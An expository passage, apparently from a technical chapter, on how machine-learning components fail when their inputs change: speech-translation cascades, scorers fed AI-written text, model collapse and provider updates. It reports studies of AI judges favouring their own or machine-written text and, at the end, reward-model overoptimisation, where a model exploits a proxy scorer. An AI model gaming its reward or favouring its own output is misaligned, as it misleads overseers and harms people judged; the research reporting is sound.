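Developers can also reduce the mismatch directly by training the translation model on the recogniser's transcripts, mistakes included, paired with correct translations. Bentivogli and colleagues noted that leading cascades used this method rather than lattices because it was simpler to build and maintain. The company NetEase used it for IWSLT 2024, replacing human transcripts in its training data with automatic ones. Its entry had the best BLEU score on three of four English–German test sets, but another team led on a different automatic measure, and human judges preferred a third team's translations overall. The ranking therefore can't show how much the method helped.

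Lam, Schamoni and Riezler (2020), in *Cascaded Models With Cyclic Feedback For Direct Speech Translation*, trained the translation model on several transcripts of each recording and used the quality of its translations as a signal for retraining the recogniser. On two German–English collections, their cascade beat an end-to-end model built from identical components and the same data by up to 3.8 and 5.1 BLEU points. These gains combine the benefit of the retraining with any advantage that a plain cascade already had. The method also fits the translation model to one recogniser's mistakes, which becomes a problem if someone later replaces the recogniser.

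#### Restoring punctuation

A separate model can add punctuation to a finished transcript, or the recogniser can output it directly. The second approach should work better for sentences like the one about the burning house, because the recogniser has access to the pause, while the separate model has only the words.

The gain from better boundaries is hard to isolate, but it could be large. *Direct Speech Translation for Automatic Subtitling* (2022) compared a cascade and an end-to-end model trained on the same data, and the cascade scored 3.9 BLEU points lower on average. Its translation model worked on one block of captions at a time, so a break in the wrong place could cut off words needed for the translation. The researchers thought this explained part of the difference.

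### What end-to-end models gain and what they cost

In an end-to-end model, an encoder turns the audio into lists of numbers and a decoder generates the translation from them. The model does not have to reduce the audio to one transcript, so pauses, tone and uncertainty about a word can all influence the translation. The newest type, the speech language model, connects an audio encoder to a large language model, which adds knowledge learned from vast amounts of text.

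The main drawback of end-to-end models is the training data they need. A cascade can learn recognition from transcribed recordings and translation from bilingual text, and both are plentiful. An end-to-end model typically needs many recordings paired with translations, which are scarce and expensive, as *MLLP-VRAIN UPV system for the IWSLT 2025 Simultaneous Speech Translation Translation task* (2025) points out. *Attention-Passing Models for Robust and Data-Efficient End-to-End Speech Translation* (2019) compared the two designs using identical components. The end-to-end model performed better when both were trained on all the data, but not when both were trained on only part of it.

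Developers can reduce the amount of paired data they need to collect by starting from a trained recogniser's encoder, or by having a translation model translate existing transcripts to create new training pairs. The end-to-end model may then inherit some of a cascade's behaviour. With enough data, the two designs can perform about equally well. *Towards Building Large Scale Datasets and State-of-the-Art Automatic Speech Translation Systems* (2024) found them closely matched across most of 14 Indian languages.

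### Head-to-head comparisons

At IWSLT, the best cascade led the best end-to-end model by 7.4 BLEU points on English–German in 2018, 1.6 in 2019 and 1.0 in 2020. Bentivogli and colleagues then asked whether the gap had closed. They built both types with the same core technology and tested them on 550 segments of talks, about 10,000 English words, for each of German, Spanish and Italian. Professional translators corrected the output, and the researchers measured how much they had to change:

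| | Cascade | End-to-end |
|---|---|---|
| Edits per 100 words, German | 28.7 | 30.2 |
| Edits per 100 words, Spanish | 30.0 | 28.2 |
| Edits per 100 words, Italian | 25.7 | 26.1 |
| Errors from misunderstood audio, all three languages | 506 | 407 |
| Untranslated words in a smaller sample, all three languages | 197 | 254 |

Of the three differences in editing, only the Spanish one was statistically significant. The end-to-end model made fewer errors in understanding the audio, especially with disfluent or overlapping speech, but it left out more words. Its audio errors are harder to find without a transcript, so the true difference in audio errors may be a little smaller.

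The gap between cascades and end-to-end systems later reopened. In 2024, four teams submitted 38 runs to IWSLT's main task for recorded speech, and every one was a cascade. This is better evidence of what teams expected to work than of how an end-to-end entry would have done. Papi and colleagues report that cascades came out ahead in 2025. Large language models probably explain much of this, since a cascade's builders can put a better language model into the translation stage without needing any recordings.

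Papi and colleagues ran the broadest recent comparison, with 12 cascades, 4 older end-to-end models and 6 speech language models on 16 test collections. All the models had fewer than 32 billion parameters, so the results don't cover the largest commercial systems. In this selection, the first two columns give translation quality, where a difference of 2 points is usually noticeable to people. The last column shows how much quality fell when speakers switched from standard Mandarin to their own dialect:

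| System | Type | Clean speech | YouTube clips | Loss on dialects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper + Aya | Cascade | 93.2 | 66.2 | 39% |
| Seamless + Aya | Cascade | 93.2 | 36.6 | 32% |
| Seamless alone | Older end-to-end | 88.6 | 26.6 | 31% |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | Speech language model | 71.0 | 39.8 | 24% |
| Voxtral | Speech language model | 94.7 | 65.2 | 18% |
| Qwen3-Omni | Speech language model | 94.4 | 66.3 | 20% |

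They concluded that cascades were the most reliable overall, but that Voxtral and Qwen3-Omni could match or beat them. The dialect results are the most relevant to error propagation. Among the systems with a dialect result, the nine cascades lost between 32 and 49 percent and the five speech language models lost between 14 and 28 percent. Perhaps the recognisers turned dialect into wrong but plausible words, which the translation models then translated as if they were correct. A small loss can also occur because a model does badly on standard Mandarin, which leaves its score less room to fall.

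For a fairer comparison, Billa paired each of three speech language models with a cascade that used the same underlying language model. One of them, Ultravox, behaved almost exactly like its cascade. When both named the wrong topic for a news item, they chose the same wrong topic 96 percent of the time. In 81 percent of those shared errors the transcript was correct, so the fault was in the language model and removing the transcript would not have helped. Access to the audio also brought little benefit in recognising emotions, where it should matter most. The three open models were right 30 to 44 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent for the best cascade. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did no better on emotions, but it beat that cascade at detecting sarcasm by 68 to 60 percent.

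### Sign language

Translation between sign languages can also use either a cascade or an end-to-end model. A cascade turns signing into text, translates the text, and generates signing from the result. The text may not record facial expressions or the use of space. *Direct Translation between Sign Languages* (2026) compared the two approaches for American, Chinese and German Sign Language. On 219 test examples, the end-to-end model's movements were closer to the reference, with an average error of 2.25, compared with 2.44 for the cascade.

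The end-to-end model's advantage in accuracy depended on examples that started from Chinese Sign Language. On the other 143 examples, the cascade had a lower error, 2.25 against 2.45. The end-to-end model, which leaves out the text, was faster, taking 270 milliseconds per input compared with 698 for the cascade's three stages.

### Does the input assumption disappear?

End-to-end training removes the assumption that the translation stage will receive clean written text. It leaves in place the assumption about the recording, which is also present in a cascade's recogniser.

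A model that takes speech directly can tolerate less noise than a cascade of a speech recognizer and a language model. Billa added background chatter as loud as the speaker to synthetic speech and asked the systems whether a film review was positive. The accuracy of Gemini 2.0 Flash fell from 90.4 to 80.2 percent, which took it from 2.0 points ahead of the best cascade to 5.6 points behind. Billa attributes the cascade's robustness to Whisper, which was trained on 680,000 hours of varied recordings. Gemini 2.0 Flash is now an old model, and newer ones may cope better, but an integrator would have to test them in noise to find out.

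Recording length is another limit. Whisper's encoder, for example, handles 30 seconds of audio at a time. At IWSLT 2026, the main entries in *Multilingual Long-Form Speech Instruction Following* (2026) had a word error rate of 7.4 percent in the track for short recordings and 26.9 percent in the track for long ones. An alternative entry reached 6.4 percent on the long recordings, so better engineering can overcome this limit once developers know about it.

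End-to-end models still confuse words that sound alike. The end-to-end model of Bentivogli and colleagues translated "I think, like her" into the Italian for "I think, like hair". In another talk, it turned "big, scary guys" into the Spanish for "the guys from Big Kerry". In a cascade, an English-speaking engineer could find an error like that by reading the transcript, but here someone had to compare the Spanish with the recording.

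## What happens when a model built for human input receives machine output?

A speech recogniser's mistakes make its transcript worse than text a person would have typed, but text from a modern language model usually looks better than what people write, with few spelling mistakes, regular sentences and tidy paragraphs. An integrator might expect a component that can handle hurried human writing to handle language model text easily.

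But the component may have learned to rely on those features. In human writing, correct spelling, length and polish tend to go with effort and ability, so a model trained on human writing can use them as signs of quality. A language model produces them whether or not the content is good. The features are familiar but the correct output for them has changed, so this is a concept shift for the component.

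### Essay scoring

ETS, which produces the GRE admission test for graduate schools, uses a program called e-rater alongside human raters to score essays. E-rater counts errors in grammar, spelling and word use, and measures word length and how the essay divides into parts. ETS developed it on essays written by people, and earlier studies found that its scores agreed well with those of human raters.

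Zhong, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating AI-Generated Essays with GRE Analytical Writing Assessment*, had ten language models write 200 essays each on two GRE topics. E-rater and professional GRE raters scored them from 0 to 6. The raters did not know that machines had written any of them. E-rater's average was higher for all ten models, including these four:

| Writer | Human raters | e-rater | Difference |
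|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 | 4.78 | 5.08 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4o | 4.67 | 5.32 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 4.17 | 4.96 | 0.79 |
| Llama 1 (13B) | 1.82 | 4.04 | 2.22 |

The human raters gave 78 percent of the Llama 1 essays a score of 2 or lower, while e-rater gave about the same share a 4 or higher. Zhong and colleagues attribute the gap to the essays' almost faultless language and shallow content, a combination that must have been rare in the human essays.

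Most of the models' essays also resembled one another more than human essays do. A scorer is likely to make the same mistake on similar essays, so averaging their scores cancels out less of the error than it would for varied essays.

Replacing e-rater with a language model may not help. *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that two language-model graders consistently marked essays down for informal or non-native phrasing. A student who has a chatbot polish the phrasing would presumably avoid the penalty without improving the argument.

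### Search engines and fluent passages

A neural retriever turns a query and each passage in a collection into lists of numbers, and ranks the passages by how well their numbers match the query's. Several studies since 2024 have found that retrievers rank machine-written passages above human-written ones with the same meaning, a tendency researchers call source bias.

*Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (Huang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) tests 13 retrievers on 14 datasets that pair human-written passages with machine-written versions designed to keep the meaning. The pairing separates bias from quality, since both versions should answer a query equally well. The paper measures bias as the human share of the top five places minus the machine share, with higher places counting for more. The result runs from −1 (all machine) to 1 (all human).

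Five of the retrievers were trained mainly on relevance labels, which record the passages that people judged to answer each query. Their results were below zero on every dataset, and 61 of the 70 were statistically significant. The other eight retrievers did not share a tendency. One of them, BCE, ranked human passages higher on 12 of the 14 datasets.

Huang and colleagues then took three retrievers that had been trained without relevance labels and trained them on MS MARCO, a large collection of labelled web queries. On that collection's own test, Contriever's result fell from 0.28 to 0.01 and SimCSE's from 0.38 to −0.05. The labels therefore seem to cause much of the bias. In MS MARCO, the passages labelled relevant are on average more predictable to a language model than the rest. Machine-written passages are also more predictable, so training on the labels can unintentionally lead a retriever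 to use predictability as a shortcut to relevance.

Predictability can't fully explain the bias. Across 57.6 million query-passage pairs, its correlation with the retrievers' scores was at most 0.033 in absolute value, which accounts for about 0.1 percent of the variation. Length doesn't explain the bias either. The machine passages were often shorter, but the bias remained after the researchers lengthened them.

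### Job applications

Employers used to learn something about an applicant from a tailored cover letter, because writing one took time. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (Pagan, Ebling and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of the website Freelancer.com in which Galdin and Silbert found that widespread use of AI made written applications much less informative, and that employers hired high-ability workers 19 percent less often as a result.

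Many employers now use language models to read job applications. For *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) had several models rewrite only the opening summary of 2,245 CVs from before language models were common. Each model then chose between its own summary and the human one. After adjusting for length, tone and other measurable features, the larger models had a "self-preference" of 67 to 82 percent. This figure is the difference between two probabilities, so 82 percent means that GPT-4o chose its own summary about 91 times in 100.

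As a second check on quality, 18 annotators compared summaries without knowing who had written them. The three models in this check chose their own summaries even when the annotators thought the human-written ones were better. But each annotator saw only 30 pairs, so the check is fairly small.

The models' preference for their own summaries mostly disappeared when the alternative came from another language model. GPT-4o chose DeepSeek-V3's summaries over its own, and no model had a significant self-preference when the annotators' judgements were used as the standard. The preference Xu and colleagues measured therefore looks more like one for machine writing in general than for a model's own work.

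Two remedies lowered the figure. Telling the models to ignore whether a person or an AI had written the text reduced it from 82 to 61 percent for GPT-4o and from 79 to 30 percent for Llama 3.3. Adding two small models and taking a majority vote reduced it to 30 percent for GPT-4o and 23 percent for Llama 3.3. The small models showed little self-preference, but they may also be poor at recognising a good summary, and they can outvote the large one.

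Pagan and colleagues tested whether it matters which model an applicant uses, without including human writing. Eleven models each wrote a letter for every one of 50 candidates for each of ten jobs, so differences between candidates could not affect the comparison between writing models. Nine models scored the letters from 1 to 10. When these evaluators saw only the letter, the scores for the highest- and lowest-scoring writing models differed by about one point on average. When they also saw the CV, the highest-scoring writing model's advantage over the average fell from 0.45 to 0.12 points.

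The remaining difference could still keep someone from getting an interview. In the worst pairing, the 25 stronger candidates for a job used a small Llama model that runs on a laptop, and the 25 weaker ones used DeepSeek V3.2. About two of the stronger candidates dropped out of the top half, beyond the two or so that random variation in the scores would have displaced.

Whether this is bias is less clear. The evaluators gave the most credit to letters that closely matched the job advertisement, and a human recruiter might do the same. Measurable features of the text explained almost as much of the difference as the writer's identity did. No human judged the letters, so the study shows that the choice of tool affects the score, but it does not show that the scores were wrong.

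### Do model judges favour their own family?

Developers also use language models to compare other models' answers, and a judge often receives answers from its own model family, such as Qwen or Llama. If the judge prefers those answers, that doesn't necessarily show bias, because they may be better.

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) compared answers from four model families using judges from the same four families, in 9,312 judgments. The researchers held the answer's family fixed and changed the judge. Answers from Yi, the weakest family, won 49.7 percent of the time with a Yi judge, which looks neutral, but only 42.1 percent with the other judges, a difference of 7.6 percentage points. In all four families, a judge from the same family raised the win rate by 3.4 to 8.4 points, and this increase didn't shrink when the researchers adjusted for human verdicts on a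 subset of the answers.

A judge that voted at random would also give Yi a win rate of about 50 percent, so the Yi result alone is weak evidence. Random voting can't explain the Qwen result, because Qwen's answers won 62.0 percent of the time with the Qwen judge and 54.4 percent with the others. Familiarity may explain much of the family effect. Text from a judge's own family was more predictable to that judge, and adjusting for this reduced the effect by 61 percent.

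The order of the answers was a bigger problem. Swapping the two answers changed the judge's choice of winner in 55.4 percent of cases.

Other studies found much less self-preference after they added controls. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) looked at questions that the judge had got wrong. A judge that can't solve a problem may guess between two answers, so it will sometimes vote for its own wrong one. As a control, they replaced the judge's answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. In one test of general instructions, Qwen2.5-7B voted for its own worse answer with an average probability of 37.6 percent, only 4.9 points more than in the control. Over 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4 percent of the apparent self-preference exceeded the control.

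*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found no significant self-preference among ten judges after allowing for the quality of the work. Some judges had seemed to favour their own work because it was good, and nearly all the other judges scored it highly too.

These results are compatible if the true effect is a few percentage points and varies between models. An effect of that size would hardly matter when one answer is clearly better, but it could change the result of a close comparison.

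### Clinical notes drafted by AI

Hospitals and doctors' practices increasingly use AI scribes, programs that listen to a consultation and draft the note. Other models then use these notes to predict a patient's risk or assign billing codes. Many of those models were trained on notes that clinicians wrote themselves.

Scribes can make notes longer or shorter. In *Ambient scribe in general practice*, notes became longer but recorded fewer symptom variables, partly because doctors hadn't said their examination findings aloud. In *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden*, notes became about 690 characters shorter. Scribes can also introduce a new kind of error. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) audited 565 notes from three commercial scribes and found a treatment recorded as given even though the clinician had explicitly retracted it.

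The closest evidence on prediction and coding models comes from Liu, Soni and Nguyen (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs*. They had three small language models rephrase millions of hospital notes, then trained prediction models on either the originals or the rephrased versions. Both kinds of notes led to about equally good predictions of death, readmission and payment category. Diagnosis coding, which requires choosing among some 8,000 codes, was 4 to 10 percent worse on the rephrased notes because they had lost details.

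Each of these models was tested on the same kind of note it was trained on. The researchers left out models trained on human notes and tested on machine notes because differences in writing style would have confounded the comparison. But a hospital that introduces a scribe and keeps its old coding model is applying a model trained on human notes to machine notes.

*AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci, 2026) tested how AI-written text in hospital records affects the language models that summarize them. The researchers took 300 records from before AI documentation and inserted AI summaries of earlier notes. Seven models then summarized each hospital stay, and the researchers compared the results with the clinician's own summary. When AI summaries made up a quarter of the record, word overlap with the clinician's summary was 0.66 to 1.13 percentage points lower than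 when copied human notes made up a quarter. The effect was small, but all seven models showed it.

The harm came from the content of the AI summaries, not their wording. When a model rephrased the copied notes but kept their content, the overlap hardly changed, so fluent machine phrasing does not by itself make an input unsuitable.

In a second experiment, a model added a diagnosis that the patient's record didn't support, worded as a possibility. The main reader included it in its summary 25 percent of the time for conditions that often accompany the patient's illness and 16 percent for those that rarely do. General quality scores barely changed, so a hospital that monitored only those scores would have missed these errors. A clinician reviewed 24 of the added diagnoses and thought only 14 were unsupported. Seven of those 14 had reached the summary, and the clinician judged that five of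 the seven would probably lead to unnecessary tests or a change in care.

Both studies used only artificial AI text. None of the studies of real scribes ran an existing prediction or coding model on the notes. *Ambient AI Scribes as Emerging Infrastructure in the Learning Health System* warns that scribes' errors may spread to such models, but its example is the Epic sepsis model, whose problems were unrelated to scribes. The risk is plausible, but there is very little evidence of how large it is.

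### Training on generated data

Machine output can also end up in the training data of the next model. If this happens repeatedly, models can lose the variety of the original data, an effect researchers call model collapse.

The normal distribution, or bell curve, provides a simple example. Suppose adults' heights have a mean of 170 centimetres and a variance of 100 (a standard deviation of 10 centimetres). Someone measures ten people and fits a normal distribution to their heights by calculating the mean and variance. They then draw ten artificial heights from the fitted distribution, fit a new distribution to those, and repeat these two steps without measuring anyone else.

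The calculated variance is the average squared distance from the sample's own mean. Ten values lie slightly closer to their own mean than to the true one, so the result is on average nine-tenths of the variance they came from. After k fits, the average variance is:

100 × 0.9^k

This gives a variance of 35 after 10 fits and about 0.5 after 50. The standard deviation is then 0.7 centimetres, so almost everyone in the fiftieth model is the same height. The mean drifts as well, so that height could easily be 160 or 180 centimetres. Dividing by nine instead of ten when calculating the variance stops the average variance across runs from shrinking. The variance in a typical run still shrinks, but a few runs with very large variances keep the average up. Larger samples slow the shrinking a lot. With 1,000 heights per round, the variance falls by only about 5 percent in 50 fits.

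A language model is most likely to lose rare words and facts. If a word doesn't occur in a sample and the next model gives it a probability of zero, the word can never return. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) defines "total collapse" as the point where the model produces only one token. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) lists two causes besides small samples: a model too simple to represent the data and a training procedure that doesn't find the best fit.

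Shumailov and colleagues made the problem widely known with a 2024 paper in *Nature*. As *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) describes it, each new model learned from data that earlier models had generated, and the models gradually lost information about the real distribution. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) replied that people usually keep their old data. It confirmed that replacing the data in each round leads towards collapse, but found that adding the generated data to the original data avoids it, for models of several sizes and designs. It also proved, for a simple mathematical model, that the error then stays below a fixed limit no matter how many rounds there are.

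This is still disputed. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites one result that collapse persists even when real and generated data are mixed, and an argument that keeping old data only delays collapse. Each round of training may need fresh real data.

Part of this dispute may be about what counts as collapse. Suppose each round of the height example uses five newly measured people and five artificial heights. The average variance then settles at 87.5 instead of falling towards zero, but ten real heights would have given 90. Someone who defines collapse as losing all variety would say the real data prevented it, while someone who counts any lasting loss could say it still happened.

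Filtering can help too, if the filter adds information from outside the loop. For example, a developer can run generated code and keep only the programs that pass tests. If the filter is another model trained on the same generated data, it may instead remove the unusual examples that were already becoming rare.

### Why an interface check misses the difference

A type check establishes that an input has the right form, such as a text of at most 1,000 words, so human and machine essays both pass. Stricter limits based on human essays wouldn't help, because machine essays have ordinary lengths and very few errors, and may fit those limits better than many human essays do. Human and machine essays differ in who produced them and in what their features imply about their quality, and the data type includes neither.

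The upstream component could supply this information with a provenance label naming the model and version that produced the text. The label works best at the source, since copying and pasting can easily remove it. A label that offers only "human" or "machine" is too crude for text that a person has edited. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026) describes a pilot in which the University of California, Irvine, health system kept more detail by preserving both the AI draft and the clinician's final version of each note in an audit trail.

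The label marking a text as human or machine-written should go to the integrator's software, which can use it to send some inputs to a person or to track results separately for each kind of text. The model that judges the text should not receive the label, because it may bias the judgment. Pagan and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model's name on a text changed judges' preferences by up to 50 percent, whether or not the name was correct.

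Separate results for human and machine input are useful only if someone has tested the component on both. The best test compares human and machine versions of the same content, as the search study did. If both the content and the writer vary, as in the GRE study, the test needs an independent standard, such as scores from blind human raters. A supplier can then report a score for each kind of input, and an integrator can weight the scores by the mix of inputs in its own system, as with the pedestrian detector's results for day and night.

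Adding machine text to the validation set but reporting one combined score would hide the difference again. Even a separate score for "machine text" can mislead, since e-rater's error ranged from 0.30 to 2.22 points depending on the writer. So the test set has to record which models wrote its texts, and the supplier has to add texts from new models when people start using them.

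## Can a better upstream model make the system worse?

An essay scorer's input changes when students start using a new language model. In a system of several models, a downstream model's input also changes whenever someone replaces an upstream model, and the replacement can make the system worse even if it scores better on its own tests.

Suppose a company uses a classifier to sort 1,000 customer emails a day. The classifier gives each email a category and a confidence score from 0 to 1. A router sends emails that score 0.9 or more straight to a department and the rest to human reviewers. The old classifier scores 700 emails at 0.9 or more but sorts only 85 percent of them correctly, so it is overconfident. The new one sorts 87 percent of the same 700 correctly. Its confidence matches its accuracy much better, so its scores never exceed 0.88. All 1,000 emails now go to the reviewers, who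 used to get 300.

Every score is still a number from 0 to 1, so an interface check passes even though the meaning of the scores has changed. The company could restore the old workload by lowering the threshold to about 0.85, but whether it should depends on why someone chose 0.9. If the company wanted 90 percent accuracy without review, the old system never delivered it, and sending everything to reviewers is correct. If 0.9 simply gave acceptable results, the company should have adjusted the threshold when it changed the model.

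People notice a flood of emails, but if a new model is more confident, fewer items reach the reviewers and nobody complains. In *HAPI*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2022) tracked commercial machine-learning services from 2020 to 2022 and found that performance changed in more than 60 percent of 63 pairings of a service with a dataset. Over one year, the confidence of Microsoft's speech service rose by 31.7 percentage points on recordings of spoken digits where its answers stayed the same, while its overall accuracy fell by 1.5 points. IBM's service became 4 points more accurate, but about a fifth of its answers changed.

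Labels can change too. In *Beware the evolving 'intelligent' web service!*, Cummaudo, Barnett and colleagues (2020) imagine an engineer who builds a fall detector for care homes on a rented image service. Three months later, the service labels some people "child" instead of "person", so staff have to check far too many alarms by hand.

### When retraining doesn't help

Retraining solves many such problems, since a downstream model can learn what the new outputs mean. Wu, Guo and colleagues showed in *Fixes That Fail* (2021) that it isn't always enough. They define a self-defeating improvement as an update that improves a model on its own test but worsens at least one downstream model, even after developers retrain all the downstream models with the same learning algorithms.

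To explain how this can happen, they split up the downstream model's expected loss. Let T be the loss of the trained downstream model. C is the lowest loss that any downstream model of its type could reach with the same upstream output, and A is the lowest that any model at all could reach with that output. B is the lowest loss possible from the original input. Then:

T − B = (A − B) + (C − A) + (T − C)

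The terms on the right are the upstream error, the approximation error and the estimation error. An upstream update can raise any of them:

- Upstream error rises if the new output lacks information that the downstream task needs. An image model may get better at telling cats from dogs by representing all dogs alike, which ruins its output for a model that identifies breeds.
- Approximation error rises if the downstream model is too simple to use the better output. In one illustration, the upstream model places each example at a point on a plane, and the downstream model separates two classes with a straight line. The new points are closer to the truth, but a straight line separates them less well.
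- Estimation error rises if the downstream model could use the better output but has too little training data. In another illustration, it has to find a curved boundary from six labelled examples. After the update the best curve is more complicated, and six examples are too few to find it.

For example, if B is 2 percent, an update might lower A from 5 to 3 percent but raise C from 7 to 9 and T from 9 to 11. The upstream output then contains more of the relevant information, but the system makes more mistakes.

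When two upstream models feed one downstream model, the best version of one depends on the other. Wu and colleagues call the resulting part of the upstream error "compatibility error". For example, two models might each estimate the distance to a car with a typical error of 2 metres. If their errors are always equal and opposite, their average is always right. If developers then improve the first model until its typical error is 1 metre and unrelated to the second's, the downstream model's typical error rises from zero to about 0.9 metres, even if it learns the best new weights (0.8 and 0.2). An update can also do harm by making two models more alike, since the second then adds less information.

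Wu and colleagues also tested a system of the kind a self-driving car might use. Two cameras photograph a street side by side. A model estimates disparity, which is how far each point shifts between the two images, and a fixed formula converts this to distance. Retrained detectors then look for cars or pedestrians in the resulting 3D map. A new disparity model lowered the average disparity error from 1.28 to 1.21. The table gives each detector's average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that reflects both missed objects and false detections:

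| Detector and task | Old disparity model | New disparity model |
|---|---|---|
| Point-RCNN, cars | 39.9 | 38.8 |
| Frustum PointNet, cars | 33.6 | 32.8 |
| Point-RCNN, pedestrians | 34.4 | 27.6 |
| Frustum PointNet, pedestrians | 43.0 | 43.1 |
| Point-RCNN, trained only on nearby pedestrians | 30.5 | 34.2 |
| Frustum PointNet, trained only on nearby pedestrians | 44.1 | 46.1 |

The new disparity model reduced the error within 20 metres from 1.32 to about 1.2, but increased it beyond 20 metres from about 1.1 to 1.2. Most cars were more than 20 metres away. An integrator with separate results for each distance range could have predicted that the system would get worse, as with the pedestrian detector's separate results for day and night.

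Those separate results would have been misleading for pedestrians. The test counted only people within 20 metres, where the new disparity model was better, yet Point-RCNN still lost almost 7 points. Its training data included distant pedestrians, whose shapes were now noisier, which probably made it harder to learn what a pedestrian looks like. When the researchers left distant pedestrians out of the training data, both detectors did better with the new disparity model than with the old one. But Point-RCNN's score of 34.2 was about the same as the 34.4 it had reached with the old model when distant pedestrians were included in training.

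The experiment used only one dataset, and the table has no margins of error, so the drops of about a point for cars may partly be due to chance. The effect on pedestrians is much larger but depends on the detector. The experiment shows that self-defeating improvements can happen in a realistic system, but it doesn't show how often they do.

### Entanglement and undeclared consumers

In 2015, Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google described the underlying difficulty in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* and called it entanglement. A model mixes its inputs, so changing one can alter the weight of every other, and "changing anything changes everything". They also warned that improving one model in a group can make the group less accurate if that model's remaining mistakes coincide more often with those of the others.

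Entanglement gets worse when teams stack corrections. Say a delivery company's model predicts arrivals five minutes too early. Another team needs accurate times, so it trains a small model to correct the predictions, and a third team builds on the corrected times. If the first team then fixes its model, the corrected times will be five minutes too late. Each added correction makes the first model harder to fix, until improving any one model makes the whole system worse, which Sculley and colleagues called an improvement deadlock.

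The first team may not know the other two exist. Teams often write a model's predictions to a shared file or log, and anyone with access can start using them. Sculley and colleagues called such users undeclared consumers. A supplier that changes a component without knowing who uses it has a different problem from the Ariane 5 integrator, who reused a component without knowing its limits. The supplier can't retest downstream models it doesn't know about, so Sculley and colleagues recommended restricting access to the predictions.

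They wrote from experience and gave no measurements of how common these problems were. *From AI Technical Debt to Agentic Technical Debt* (2026) lists the same three problems for systems in which several AI agents use one another's outputs.

### Hosted language models that change under their users

Many integrators use a language model hosted by a provider, who decides when to change it. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They asked the models whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime and told them to think step by step. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0 to 51.1 percent, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6 to 76.2 percent. The June version of GPT-4 had stopped writing out its steps, and its answers averaged 4 characters, down from 638 in March. It called nearly every number composite, which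 was right about half the time.

The blog post *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2023) pointed out that the first version of the study tested only prime numbers, so a model that always answered "composite" seemed to have lost its ability altogether. The post also objected to a programming test in which the newer model did worse because it added other text to its code. Narayanan and Kapoor saw no evidence that GPT-4 had become less capable, but agreed that it now responded differently to certain prompts. They were probably right about capability, but the added text would still break software that runs the model's output unmodified.

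In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) studied whether models meet requirements that a prompt leaves out. They collected 60 plausible requirements for three tasks, such as planning trips, and put only some of them in each prompt. Even so, in 41.1 percent of cases, the models met an unstated requirement more than 98 percent of the time, so a developer might never notice that the prompt omitted it.

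The researchers then moved the prompts between three versions of GPT-4o and three of Llama 3. Performance on a requirement got worse in 22.9 percent of cases. Drops of more than 20 percent affected 5.9 percent of unstated requirements, almost twice the share for stated ones. After one GPT-4o update, the model was 48 percent less likely to "produce skimmable outputs" when the prompt didn't include that requirement. Stating every requirement doesn't easily solve this, because accuracy on the stated requirements fell by up to 19 percent as prompts grew longer.

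Newer models change in the same way. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Kirgis and colleagues that tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name, and found that the balance of harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. Faults in the provider's systems can also cause such changes. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) describes Anthropic's account of three bugs in 2025, one of which misrouted up to 16 percent of requests for Claude Sonnet 4.

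An update that raises average accuracy can still break some answers. Researchers use the term "negative flip" for a case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) looked at updates within four families of small open models. The old models solved between 121 and 296 of 500 programming tasks, and their successors failed 17 to 40 of the tasks the old models had solved. Across all the study's tasks, the successors were still 4 to 20 percentage points better on average.

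### Optimising against a learned scorer

A system can also get worse without any component being replaced, if developers train an upstream model, or select its outputs, to get high scores from a downstream one. For example, many developers train language models with a reward model, which learns from people's choices between pairs of answers to predict which answer people would prefer. As the language model changes to get higher scores, it produces answers unlike those the reward model was trained on, including some that the reward model mistakenly scores highly, a problem researchers call overoptimisation.

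Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it. Since human judgements are expensive, they let a large "gold" reward model stand in for people and trained smaller proxy models on its choices. They then optimised answers against a proxy and tracked the gold score. In the simplest method, best-of-n, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks one. They measured how far this moves the distribution of answers with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n. With d as its square root, the gold score was:

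R = d(α − βd)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. The gold score rises at first, peaks at d = α/(2β) and then falls. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the gold score peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5, which corresponds to about 1,400 candidate answers. With 60,000 candidates, it falls to about 1.16, although the proxy score is still rising. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to 1,000 candidates, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

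For reinforcement learning, which adjusts the language model itself, the formula was R = d(α − β log d). Larger proxies and more training data delayed the decline. Penalizing KL divergence only had the same effect as stopping earlier.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model, so removing the reward model doesn't remove the problem of overoptimization.

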